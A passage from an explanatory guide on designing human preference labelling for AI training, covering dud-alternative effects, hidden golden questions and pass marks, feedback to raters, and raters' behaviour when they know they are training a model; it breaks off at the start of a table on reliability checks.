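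Psychologists had already found such an effect outside line-ups. Windschitl and Chambers (2004), in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, ran six experiments with students on "duds", alternatives so implausible that hardly anyone takes them seriously. In one question, students judged how likely it was that pizza had won a survey of American children's favourite dinner. Some saw only pizza and hamburger as options, while others also saw aubergine parmesan and grilled fish. Students who saw the duds thought pizza was more likely to have won, even though adding options can't increase its chances.

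The table shows average judgements about one plausible option in each question. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

| What students gave | Questions | Without duds | With duds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood from 1 to 11 | Surveys | 8.55 | 9.37* |
| Likelihood from 1 to 11 | Trivia | 7.31 | 8.07* |
| Imaginary bet of up to $5 | Surveys | $3.36 | $3.77* |
| Imaginary bet of up to $5 | Trivia | $2.92 | $3.28* |
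| Percentage chance | Surveys | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| Percentage chance | Trivia | 57.7% | 59.2% |

The bets suggest that duds changed what students believed, not only how they used the scale. People seem to think more carefully about how the chances add up when they give percentages. This may reduce the effect of duds without removing it, because the averages still rose slightly in both rows. They also rose when another group answered the survey questions (67.5% to 70.4%, p = 0.08).

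In another experiment, students rated how they felt about their chances of winning raffles, using a nine-point scale. A student holding 39 tickets against one player with 31 has a 55.7% chance of winning. Adding two players with two and three tickets reduces that to 52.0%, yet students felt better about their chances, and the average rating rose from 6.23 to 6.81. Across eight such sets of raffles, adding duds (players with very few tickets) raised the average from 6.09 to 6.46. Adding players with somewhat more tickets than the duds did not raise it (5.90).

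The result for these mediocre players is evidence that people don't simply average their rivals' strength, since mediocre players also lower the average. Windschitl and Chambers prefer the explanation that people compare their option with each rival in turn, and that easy wins make it look stronger. They acknowledge that a mixture of averaging and adding could also explain the raffle results.

In the last experiment, 193 students were told to judge raffles as accurately as possible. When they gave percentages and took their time, duds correctly lowered their estimates, by 3.8 points on average. But when they marked an unnumbered line after seeing the raffle for only three seconds, duds raised their estimates by 4.0 points. *Contingent Approaches to Making Likelihood Judgments about Polychotomous Cases* (Windschitl and Krizan, 2005) likewise found that non-numeric scales and time pressure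 made people rely more on quick comparisons.

### Whether accuracy rises too

Windschitl and Chambers did not study whether duds made answers more accurate. Charman, Wells and Joy studied this in 2011 using line-ups. In their simplest experiment, people watched a video of a man planting a bomb and had to pick him from a line-up that didn't include him, so every choice was wrong. Some saw photos of two men who looked moderately like him, while others saw the same two plus four men who looked very different from him. Average confidence was 6.6 out of 10 with two photos and 7.9 with six, even though the choices were no more accurate.

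In a later experiment, the team varied how different the four extra fillers looked. Only the least similar group raised confidence significantly, so the effect may require fillers who are obviously out of place.

*The Dud-Alternative Effect in Memory for Associations* (Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and Higham, 2014) measured both confidence and accuracy. Students memorised word pairs, then saw one word with two possible partners, the correct one and one that had appeared with different words. Some trials also included a third word that the students had never seen during the experiment. The students rated their confidence in each option from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted the highest-rated option as the student's choice.

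| Experiment | Students | Correct without the new word | Correct with the new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| New word in every trial of one block | 40 | 69% | 67% |
| New word in a random half of trials | 24 | 70% | 73% |

Neither difference in accuracy was significant, but confidence rose significantly in both experiments, for wrong options as well as right ones. The second experiment shows that a dud affects the trial it appears in, not just people's general confidence during the session. With so few students, a change of a few points in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

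### What may carry over to preference labelling

Some of the noise in line-ups arises because witnesses must rely on their memory of the culprit. This has no equivalent in labelling, where raters can reread both responses, though they can still misjudge or overlook things. Many preference comparisons also lack the single right answer that a line-up has, so there may be no hit rate for a filler to improve.

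Fillers can absorb guesses, but this is less useful to a developer than to the police. Suppose 10% of raters choose at random and the rest prefer response A to B 73% of the time. With only two responses, A gets 70.7% of the choices. With a filler, a third of the random choices land on it and the developer can discard them. A then gets 71.4% of the remaining choices, which is a small gain for adding a third response. An obviously bad filler would also fail to catch raters who skim, because they read enough to avoid it.

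Choosing fillers to resemble or differ from the suspect is even harder to copy in preference labelling. The police know which person in the line-up is the suspect, but a developer comparing A with B usually wants to learn about both. If the fillers are deliberately unlike A, A may stand out for reasons unrelated to its quality, just as the innocent suspect stood out in the second experiment.

Matching line-up fillers to the witness's description has a closer parallel in preference labelling. If a prompt asks for three sentences in French, a rater can easily rule out a filler in English, just as a witness can rule out a clean-shaven man in a line-up for a bearded thief. A designer who needs a plausible filler could require it to follow every explicit instruction in the prompt but let its content differ. No one has tested whether this improves preference labels.

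The effect on confidence seems more likely to carry over, because it has appeared in judgements about trivia, raffles, faces and word pairs. A poor filler could also make both good responses look better in absolute terms. In one of Windschitl and Chambers' experiments, students gave higher ratings of how much children like pizza, compared with all dinner foods, when the question mentioned the duds. Raters might therefore become less willing to mark two mediocre responses as "both bad". One of the line-up experiments found a similar effect when witnesses could say that the culprit wasn't there: 32% picked an innocent person from two photos, and 50% did so when the line-up also contained duds. Two later experiments by the same team found no significant increase, so this part of the evidence is weak.

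### Testing an easy filler on AI responses

The prediction for preference labelling is that an easy filler makes raters more confident in their choice between two good responses, but no more accurate. A designer can test this on pairs where one response is known to be better, for example because an expert has confirmed a subtle error in the other. As in the decoy test, a random half of the raters would see only the pair, and the rest would also see a filler. Here, though, the filler has to be clearly worse than both responses, such as an answer to a different question.

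After choosing, raters in both groups should say how sure they are that their choice is better than the other good response, which the screen can highlight. If they instead say how sure they are that they picked the best response on the screen, the two groups are answering different questions.

In the simplest line-up experiment, duds raised confidence by about half a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 63 raters per version, each making one judgement, with the same 80% chance of detection as in the decoy calculation. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80% would take about 1,090 independent labels per version, so a small test could detect the increase in confidence but miss a real improvement in accuracy.

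If the prediction holds, confidence ratings from sets with and without easy fillers aren't comparable. A developer who gives confident labels more weight in training would be giving some labels extra weight partly because the set included a bad third response. Asking raters for a percentage chance and giving them enough time might reduce the problem, and the test can include a version that does both.

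## Hidden questions with known answers

A rater's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so to tell careful raters from careless ones, developers usually hide golden questions, which are items with known answers, among the ordinary comparisons. For example, one of two responses might convert miles to kilometres by dividing where it should multiply. A rater who prefers that response may have made a single mistake, but one who misses several such errors probably isn't reading. The developer can then retrain the rater, withhold a bonus or discard the labels.

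Researchers seldom report checks of this kind. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how people evaluate long AI-written texts, found that only 6% of papers used attention checks or similar methods to filter out poor data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes stricter checks for its preference dataset. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in training, and a batch of work stayed in training until raters had passed at least 85% of its tests. The researchers also removed more than 350 raters who failed several quality checks.

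### Choosing the questions

A golden question needs a nearly certain answer and should look like any other item, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. If careful raters would split evenly, as they might over two sensible accounts of the history of the bed, a rater's choice doesn't show whether they made an effort. If raters can spot the golden questions, they can concentrate on those and rush through the rest.

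A check that openly tells the rater to select Response 1 has an unambiguous answer, but it is easy to recognise and tests only whether someone is reading. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments, one candidate passed such checks but hardly agreed with the other raters about which comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The candidate's average agreement with them was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

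To find realistic golden questions cheaply, the golden-questions paper proposes four steps:

1. A reward model scores both responses in every pair and converts the gap into a probability *p* that the first is better.
2. The developer calculates the certainty of each pair as 2 × |*p* − ½|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a sure winner.
3. The developer keeps the pairs with the highest certainty.
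4. Experts review these pairs and remove any that are unsuitable.

The researchers tested the ranking on six preference datasets. In most of them, the reward model matched the recorded label on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. A set of 100 such pairs could still contain several doubtful answers, so the experts' review is worth paying for.

This procedure can pass on the reward model's preferences. If the model has learned to favour long answers, many of the pairs it scores with most confidence will contain one long answer and one short one, and a careful rater who likes brevity will fail the checks. The remaining raters will tend to agree with the old reward model, and the next one will be trained on their labels. Experts can catch some of these pairs if they label them without seeing the model's choice.

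The pairs with the most certain answers are also the easiest, and easy questions reveal only some kinds of carelessness. The table shows how often three raters would pick the better response. The first is careful, the second guesses on half the items and reads the rest properly, and the third skims everything, which halves the effect of the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Reward model's probability for the better response | Careful | Guesses on half | Skims everything |
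|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 75% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 75% |
| 73% | 73% | 62% | 62% |

Raters who skim do almost as well as careful raters on the easiest questions. The designer therefore needs questions whose answers are certain but easy to miss, such as a pair in which one response has a wrong unit in the fourth step of a calculation. Pairs with less certain answers don't work well, because careful raters may disagree about them. A reward model's certainty can't identify suitable questions, since it may be low for both subtle errors and matters of taste.

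Someone therefore has to write the harder checks. *Play Favorites* (2025) created responses that deserved low ratings on particular qualities, which avoids relying on a reward model. Raters got over 97% of these checks right in the final dataset, though the study had already removed people who repeatedly failed. Checks made this way can still be too easy if the flaws are obvious.

### An experiment with 90 raters

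The paper that introduced the four-step procedure also compared realistic golden questions with instructed ones. Ninety people on the crowdwork site Prolific each earned £1 for judging which of two responses was safer, for nine prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Seven items were ordinary and two were golden. Raters were told they would get a £0.50 bonus for passing an attention check, and they received it if they got both golden questions right.

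For 45 raters, the golden questions were the two pairs with the reward model's most certain predictions. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added line telling them which response to select. The table shows how often raters' answers to the seven ordinary questions matched the labels already in the dataset.

| Type of check | Raters who passed both | Raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
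| Realistic golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The paper concludes that realistic questions are better at identifying good raters, which is plausible because these questions require the same judgement as the ordinary items. But the two gaps differ by only 4.1 points, and the paper reports no significance test. By a rough calculation, the standard error of that difference is at least 5 points, however many raters passed in each group.

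The instructed checks may also have been unfair to some careful raters. One told people to select a response that explained how to hurt an ex-partner on social media, although the main task was to choose the safer response, so someone who followed the main instruction would have failed the check. The ordinary questions were fairly easy, since a reward model gave the recorded winner at least a 90% chance on each, so the experiment provides little evidence about close pairs.

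The paper also suggests that realistic questions influenced raters' behaviour more strongly, but comparing raters who passed with those who failed can't show this. Careful raters are more likely to pass and to do well on the other items, so a gap would appear even if the checks changed nobody's effort. The results show that the checks separated more accurate raters from less accurate ones. To find out whether checks make people more careful, a designer could randomly assign some raters to a version without checks or a bonus, then compare the average accuracy of everyone in each version.

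### How many checks and what pass mark

Two golden questions are too few to judge an individual rater. The table shows the chance of passing for a rater who guesses on every item and gets 50% of golden questions right, one who guesses on half the items and gets 75% right, and a careful one who gets 95% right.

| Pass mark | Guesses throughout | Guesses on half | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 25% | 56% | 90% |
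| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 53% | 98.8% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 41% | 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 0.02% | 9% | 92% |

Suppose a team hires 90 careful raters and 10 who guess. Requiring correct answers to two out of two hidden questions would remove about nine of the careful raters and only seven or eight of the guessers. Requiring 8 out of 10 would remove one careful rater and nine or ten guessers. Raters who guess on half the items are much harder to catch. Requiring 18 out of 20 stops most of them but also fails about 8% of careful raters, so raters who fail deserve a second look before the developer discards their work.

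The pass mark also has to suit the number of options. According to Checco, Bates and Demartini's *All That Glitters is Gold* (2018), the crowdwork platform CrowdFlower started each job with a quiz of ten golden questions and used a default pass mark of 70%. With two options per question, someone guessing would pass 17% of the time. *Benchmarking Soundtrack Recommendation Systems with SRBench* (2013), which also used two options, set a mark of 65% but applied it only after a rater had answered at least 100 questions, with one check for every five ordinary items. Roughly one guesser in ten would still pass.

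Developers pay for answers to golden questions without learning anything new about the responses, so they have a reason to use few of them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of golden questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a rater provides. A rater who gives 100 labels would get 10 golden questions, and one who gives 400 would get 20.

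### Raters who do just enough to pass

These calculations assume that each rater's effort is fixed, but when a bonus depends on the result, raters can work just hard enough to pass. Suppose a developer wants raters to get 95% of the checks right but sets the pass mark at 80%. With 500 checks, a rater who gets 85% right would miss the bonus only about once in a thousand times, so working harder would earn them almost nothing more.

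The developer therefore has to move the pass mark closer to 95%, so that raters who slack risk losing the bonus. But then a rater who works as hard as the developer wants will sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck, and raters who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept this.

The golden-questions paper proves that, with a well-chosen mark, the chance of such an undeserved failure shrinks in proportion to 1 / √(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of checks. Increasing *n* from 25 to 100 cuts the chance by about 58%. If effort were fixed above the mark, the chance would shrink exponentially, and the same increase could cut it from 10% to about 0.01%.

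Paying raters for each correct golden answer removes the need for a pass mark. In theory, the developer's loss compared with observing effort directly is then proportional to 1 / *n*, so four times as many checks cut it by three-quarters. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by some of the same researchers, proves that no other payment scheme improves on that rate. However, the golden-questions paper notes that a pass mark gives the developer clearer control over how much effort raters choose.

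Both results describe long-run rates and omit constants, so they don't show which scheme is cheaper with 20 checks. They also assume that raters understand the scheme and put the same effort into golden and ordinary items. The experiment with 90 raters used only one bonus scheme, so it didn't test the theory's predictions about pay.

### Raters who learn to spot the checks

Raters who recognize golden questions can put more effort into them than into other items. They can recognize a golden question even when it looks like every other item, because developers usually have few of them and show them to many people, so they recur more often than the rest.

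Checco and colleagues designed a browser plug-in that helps raters spot golden questions, the hidden questions with known answers, by how often they repeat. It turns each item on the rater's screen into a short digital fingerprint and sends that to a shared server. The server counts how often each item has appeared and, without needing the answers, flags the ones that are probably golden.

In a job with 2,000 ordinary items and 100 golden questions, each rater might take a quiz of ten golden questions, then see a page with nine ordinary items and one golden question. After 50 raters, each golden question has appeared 5.5 times on average and each ordinary item about 0.2 times.

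The team tested the plug-in in a simulation, using the logs of two real jobs in which people had classified political texts. The simulated raters answered only the items that the plug-in flagged. After an initial period in which the plug-in gathered counts, they needed about half the original time in one job and as little as a fifth in the other. Their average accuracy stayed above the 70% pass mark, so the checks would not have caught them.

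The simulation assumed that raters would neglect the other items, but participants in an experiment didn't. For *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), the same three researchers recruited 244 people to classify customer reviews of clothes and shoes. When a tool correctly flagged every golden question, people spent longer on those items, but average accuracy across each page rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. When the tool missed a third of the golden questions and was unsure about another third, accuracy was no different from that of people without the tool. But the researchers supplied the tool, and people who seek one out to save time may behave differently.

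A larger pool of golden questions makes repeats less noticeable. Checco and colleagues estimated that raising the share of golden questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the labelling cost, because experts have to prepare the answers. Using a reward model to select existing pairs could reduce that cost. Keeping the same raters for longer also helps, because fewer people take the opening quiz and nobody sees the same golden question twice.

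Pairs that are easy for a reward model are probably easy for a chatbot too, so a rater could paste every item into a chatbot and pass the checks without spotting them. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) prohibited the use of AI, blocked known browser agents, and flagged people who selected and copied text from an item. The paper acknowledges that no protocol can fully rule out AI use.

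## What to tell raters about their answers

A developer who hides golden questions in the work knows how often each rater gets them right, and has to decide whether to tell the rater. Revealing the answer to a question makes it useless for testing at least that rater again, but raters who never hear about their mistakes will probably keep making them.

Feedback can change a rater's skill, effort and calibration (how well stated confidence matches accuracy). It can also bring raters closer to a shared standard. The table lists the main kinds of feedback and the training raters receive before they start.

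| What raters get | What it could improve | What it could distort |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong on items with known answers | Skill, effort, calibration | Raters may learn an accidental pattern in those items |
| Their rate of agreement with other raters | Effort, shared standards | Raters may guess the majority's choice and hide their own |
| A reviewer's explanation | Skill, shared standards | Raters may copy the reviewer's taste |
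| Bare approval, such as "good work" | Effort | Confidence may rise whether or not the label is right |
| Rules and worked examples before the task | Skill, shared standards | Raters may apply a rule where it doesn't fit |

Experiments that test these on preference labels are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

### Right or wrong after each answer

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested immediate feedback on a task that resembles preference labelling but has a known answer. They had GPT-4o continue real Czech texts from their first 500 words, then paired about 100 words of each continuation with about 100 words of the real one. Each of 254 native speakers read 17 pairs. For each pair, they said which text was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how confident they were on a scale from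 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the right answer after every pair or only their overall results at the end.

| | Feedback after each pair | No feedback until the end |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| Average confidence | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Change in the odds of being right with each later pair | +5% | −1% (not significant) |
| Change in those odds with each extra point of confidence | +9% (not significant) | −13% |

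Average confidence was almost the same with and without feedback, although accuracy differed by nearly ten points. Without feedback, people were right less than half the time when they chose the highest confidence rating, so a developer who gave those answers extra weight would have made the data worse. With feedback, the highest-confidence answers were much more accurate.

There is stronger evidence that feedback removed misplaced confidence than that it made confidence a good guide to accuracy. Within the feedback group, the link between confidence and accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Milička and colleagues analysed the groups with and without feedback separately, but a rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that the difference in this link between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

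At first, most participants tended to assume that a person had written the easier text in each pair, but they found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. The feedback group relied on this assumption less. A few people without feedback were wrong on most pairs, probably because they followed a bad rule throughout, and nobody in the feedback group did that.

Accuracy kept rising during the session, and people relied less on readability, which looks more like learning than effort, though feedback may also have made people try harder. Nobody took a later test without feedback, so it's unclear how long the improvement lasts. All the AI texts came from one model, and people may have learned to recognise patterns in that model's writing.

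A rater who trusts long answers is in a similar position to the people who trusted readable ones. Feedback could correct the habit if the developer can show that a particular long answer was wrong. If the two answers differ only in tone, the developer has no error to show the rater.

### When the right answers follow a pattern

Raters can also learn from how often each kind of answer is correct. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) had Mechanical Turk workers sort search results by relevance. The workers began with a training period, later saw more items with known answers, and were told when they got one wrong. The researchers varied how often each category was the correct answer in training. Individual workers were most precise, and majority votes most accurate, when the training items were spread evenly across the categories.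 An uneven mix can teach workers to expect the most common answer.

It's easy to make the first and second responses correct equally often, but harder to notice patterns in the responses themselves. Suppose a developer reveals the answers to 20 golden questions, and the longer response is correct in 16 of them. A rater who learns to pick the longer response gets 80% right without reading, and may then do the same with ordinary pairs. This pattern is especially likely if a reward model that favours length picked the golden questions.

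Before using the golden questions, the developer can check whether simple rules predict the right answers. Always picking the longer response should be right about half the time, and so should always picking the one with more headings or the more cautious one.

### Training before the task

Training raters before the task can improve every label, including the first. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Clark and others briefly trained people to spot AI text. People received instructions about useful cues, examples with explanations, or correctly labelled pairs with explanations. All three seemed to help, but only the examples had a significant effect.

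In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people turn what they want into a choice. Participants learned a game in which a van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared short clips of the van's route. The two main formulas the researchers considered for how people might choose were partial return, which adds up the points within the clip, and regret, which measures how far the van's moves fell short of the best possible play.

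Suppose the van starts ten moves from its destination, so it can still score 50 − 10 = 40. In clip A it drives three moves the wrong way but collects two coins. In clip B it drives three moves towards the destination and collects nothing.

| | Points in the clip | Best score still possible afterwards | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −3 + 2 = −1 | 50 − 13 = 37 | 36 | 4 |
| Clip B | −3 | 50 − 7 = 43 | 40 | 0 |

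When these numbers are used as scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, partial return predicts that 88% of people prefer A, and regret predicts that 98% prefer B. An algorithm that assumes the wrong score will therefore learn incorrectly from an honest answer.

The team tried three ways to get people to judge clips by a chosen formula: showing them the relevant quantity beside each clip, teaching them to calculate it, and rewording the question. The training included a worked example and practice with feedback. In one version, participants trained on the van game and then labelled clips from a new game about a spaceship. The team also learned a reward function (a rule that assigns points to moves) from each group's labels and checked how often it led to nearly perfect play. The table compares each group with people who had no intervention.

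| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Formula they aimed for | Effect on labels | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantity | 39–42 | Partial return | Closer to the formula | Better |
| Showed the quantity | 42–43 | Regret | Closer to the formula | Better |
| Trained people, same game | 10 | Partial return | Closer to the formula | Worse |
| Trained people, same game | 10 | Regret | Closer to the formula | Better |
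| Trained people, new game | 10 | Partial return | Closer to the formula | Better |
| Trained people, new game | 10 | Regret | No clear change | Better |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Partial return | Slightly closer | Better |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Regret | Slightly closer, not significant | Better |

Showing people the quantity proves that their choices can shift, but it isn't practical because the developer would already need to know the reward function. Training is practical, and its effect carried over to the new game for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game was too tiring. People in the regret group reported more trouble focusing and following the formula. Untrained people's choices also already matched regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

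In the rewording test, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved labels slightly towards partial return, and asking which reflected better decision-making had an even smaller effect on regret. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the van to random places, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to move labels towards a third formula, based on a clip's expected outcome. The only significant shift was towards regret. A small change in wording can evidently move labels in an unintended direction.

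Most of these groups were very small. The significance tests compared individual labels, and ten people giving 50 labels each provide less evidence than 500 people giving one each, so the p-values may be too low.

These formulas give different predictions only for sequences of decisions, so the distinction largely disappears when a rater compares two single responses to a prompt. The results could matter more for rating a long conversation or an AI agent's work on a many-step task, but the experiments didn't include either.

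### A reviewer's explanation

Telling a rater only that an answer was wrong doesn't explain what to do differently. A reviewer can explain that and answer the rater's questions. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators at IBM for about a year as they wrote conversations with a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. The annotators had to ask difficult questions, find better passages and correct the chatbot's answers.

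Seven internal workers could message the researchers, join video calls and get personal replies. Forty external workers, hired through another company, sent questions and received comments only through an intermediary, who met the researchers weekly and decided how to pass feedback on.

In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy for the chatbot. The researchers then explained what they wanted, improved the instructions and added automatic hints to the writing tool.

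| Average per conversation | Internal, pilot | External, pilot | Internal, afterwards | External, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Corrected answers | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 7.3 |

Reviewers later accepted 87% of the internal group's conversations and 69% of the external group's. The external figure would have been lower if the outside company had not already rejected 309 of the group's 800 conversations in an earlier check. If the reviewed conversations were typical of the rest, about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both checks.

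The similar pilot results make it less likely that the internal workers were better from the start. But feedback wasn't the only difference between the groups. IBM paid internal workers by the hour and external ones for each accepted conversation, which gave the external workers little reason to write longer ones. Most of the internal workers had at least five years' experience, while most of the external workers who answered a survey had less than three. The internal workers were also the reviewers, so they may have favoured conversations written in their own style. Rosenthal and colleagues say this was not a controlled study.

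The survey also suggests that practice doesn't reliably correct a misunderstanding. Workers had to put the steps of the task in order. All seven internal workers got the order right, but three of the ten external workers who had written more than 100 conversations did not.

Direct contact with raters also helped the researchers. Internal workers reported which parts of the task were confusing, and the same problems turned up in the external group's work, so the researchers used the reports to improve that group's tutorials. A developer who can't talk to every rater could talk to a few and use their reports to improve the tutorials for the rest.

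For preference labelling, a useful explanation would identify the mistake, such as a wrong date in the second paragraph, and why it matters. A rater told "We prefer the first response" learns only what the reviewer likes. Rosenthal's workers wrote conversations rather than comparing responses, so the study doesn't show how much explanations would improve preference labels.

### Bare approval

Praise can change how confident people remember being. Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield (1998) showed this with eyewitnesses in *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"*. People watched a security video of a gunman and tried to pick him out of a set of photos. The gunman wasn't in the set, so all 352 people who chose someone were wrong. The researchers told some of them that they had identified the suspect. These people later remembered being more certain when they chose, and having a better view of the gunman,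 than people who were told nothing.

People who denied that the comment had influenced them were affected just as much. In a second experiment, the researchers asked some people how certain they were and only then made the comment. This reduced the effect but didn't remove it from every measure. Douglass and Steblay confirmed the main result in a 2006 meta-analysis of 20 tests with more than 2,400 people.

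A message such as "Great work!" after each label could have a similar effect. The rater may take it as a sign that the label was right, even if the developer only means it as thanks, and any confidence rating given afterwards would partly reflect the message. The effect may be weaker for raters because they can reread the responses, but it is still easy to ask for confidence first.

Praise could also make raters more confident about later pairs, even if they record their confidence in each answer before being praised for it. The eyewitness experiments don't show whether this happens, because they measured people's memories of a choice they had already made.

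### When agreement rises but the labels get worse

The main objection to feedback is that it can teach raters to predict their employer's taste. Agreement then rises, which makes the data look better even though the labels are a worse record of what people prefer.

Suppose a user asks how to cope after losing a job. One response is warm and the other is practical, and 60% of users prefer the warm one. Raters initially split the same way. After each label, the developer shows the rater whether most other raters agreed, and pays a bonus if they did. Half of the raters who prefer practical answers then start choosing the warm one.

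| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choosing the warm response | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that two random raters agree | 52% | 68% |
| Implied Bradley–Terry score gap | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| Users who prefer the warm response | 60% | 60% |

A reward model fitted to the later labels would predict that 80% of users prefer the warm response. The score gap has more than tripled even though nobody has changed their mind about which response they would rather receive.

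A reviewer's comments can have the same effect. Raters whose pay depends on acceptance have a reason to learn what the reviewer likes, and the reviewer may not notice that they are teaching it. If a reviewer dislikes bullet points and keeps finding small faults in responses that use them, raters will learn to avoid choosing those responses.

Some tasks, however, need a shared standard. Suppose a company has decided that its model should never identify private individuals from photographs. A rater who disagrees may have a reasonable view, but a label in favour of naming the person doesn't help the company train a model that follows its rule. The rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" also needs correcting, because they are answering a different question from everyone else.

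The objection is therefore strong for matters of taste and weak for facts and written rules. Before giving feedback, a reviewer can ask whether the better response is better because of something the rater could check, such as a calculation, a source or a line in the instructions. If the reviewer just likes it more, they shouldn't pass that preference on to the rater. If several reviewers keep making the same judgement but can't point to a rule, the developer may need to write one and give it to everyone.

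This distinction will sometimes be hard to make. A reviewer who marks down a medical answer for sounding too certain might be making a factual criticism or might dislike blunt language. Asking a second reviewer to label the pair without seeing the first one's comments would help separate the two.

Agreement can't show whether the feedback worked, because it rises both when raters learn a useful standard and when they learn the reviewer's taste. The developer needs a separate check, such as labels from experts or users who haven't seen the feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could run such a check because they had invented the scoring rules for their game. Training people to label by partial return made their labels match that formula more closely, but the reward function learned from those labels was worse. The researchers attribute this to partial return itself, since different reward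 functions can fit the same labels.

### When people know they are training AI

Raters may also change their answers without any feedback, because they want the model to learn something. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. The participants received offers of $1 to $6 over 24 rounds, half from an AI and half from other people. Their bonus was 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round.

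In the first experiment, 110 people were told that their choices would train an AI they would play with in a later session, while 103 were told nothing about training. Those training the AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3. They may have done this to get better offers for themselves later, so the second experiment added a group whose AI would play only with other people. This group rejected low offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves, and more often than people who weren't training one.

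This behaviour cost participants little. A participant who rejected a $3 offer lost 15 cents, and only if the program drew that round for the bonus. People in the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, so some may have behaved differently because they felt watched.

People who change their behaviour when they train an AI can continue to behave differently after the training ends. In five further experiments for *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool invited people to play again and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still played differently. If a developer wants a comparison group of raters who don't think they are training a model, they should therefore recruit new people for it.

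It isn't clear what these people were trying to achieve. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers told participants they would train an AI to respond to offers rather than make them. Accepting low offers would have earned participants more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests they were following intuition more than a plan. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a WashU news article about the 2024 experiments, Kool also says people may not have been thinking about future consequences.

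None of these experiments involved comparing AI responses, but preference raters usually know their answers will train a model. They may therefore choose what they think a model ought to say, which can differ from what they would like to read. Someone might enjoy a sarcastic reply and still think a model shouldn't give it to strangers. Both judgements could be useful, but the developer can't interpret the labels if some raters give one and some the other.

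Developers can make clear in the instructions whether they want a personal preference ("Which response would you rather receive?") or a rule ("Which response should the model give to anyone who asks this?"). Rewording had only small effects in the van game, which suggests that the question alone may not be enough, so a few examples would help. A designer can also give each question to a random half of the raters and see whether the labels differ.

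### A procedure for giving feedback

A developer can give feedback and measure its effect at the same time:

1. Collect golden questions with answers that a reviewer can defend by pointing to a fact or a written rule. Divide them randomly into questions for feedback and questions that will stay secret, and check both sets for simple patterns such as length.
2. Give all raters the same instructions and training, then randomly assign some of them to a group that gets no feedback. The two groups should have the same pay and the same mix of work.
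3. Record the label and the rater's confidence before showing any response from the developer. Raters shouldn't be able to change either one afterwards.
4. Reveal the answers to the feedback questions with a short reason. Tell raters when they were right as well as when they were wrong, but leave out general praise.
5. Don't give feedback on matters of taste, including how often other raters agreed.
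6. Compare the groups on the secret questions, looking at accuracy and at whether confident answers are right more often. Then compare their choices on ordinary pairs that differ mainly in taste.

If accuracy rises from 55% to 65%, roughly as it did in the experiment on AI-written text, about 400 labels per group on secret questions would usually be enough to detect the difference. A rise from 75% to 80% would take about 1,090 labels per group, as in the test of easy fillers, or 22 questions for each of 50 raters. Both numbers should be somewhat higher in practice, because answers from the same rater aren't independent.

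Useful feedback should make raters more accurate on the secret questions without greatly changing their choices on matters of taste. If those choices shift, raters may have learned what the developer likes, or they may be reading more carefully. To tell which, the developer can show the same pairs to a panel of users who have had no feedback and plenty of time to read. If the raters' choices have moved away from the panel's, the developer should stop the feedback and look for the comments that caused the shift.

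## Testing whether the labels are reliable

Golden questions and feedback cover only the pairs that have a defensible answer. On other pairs, a designer can still check whether a label stays the same when something changes that shouldn't matter, such as the day or the order of the outputs on the screen. It's best to do this before training, while there is time to fix the instructions and collect new labels.

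| Check | A bad result | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
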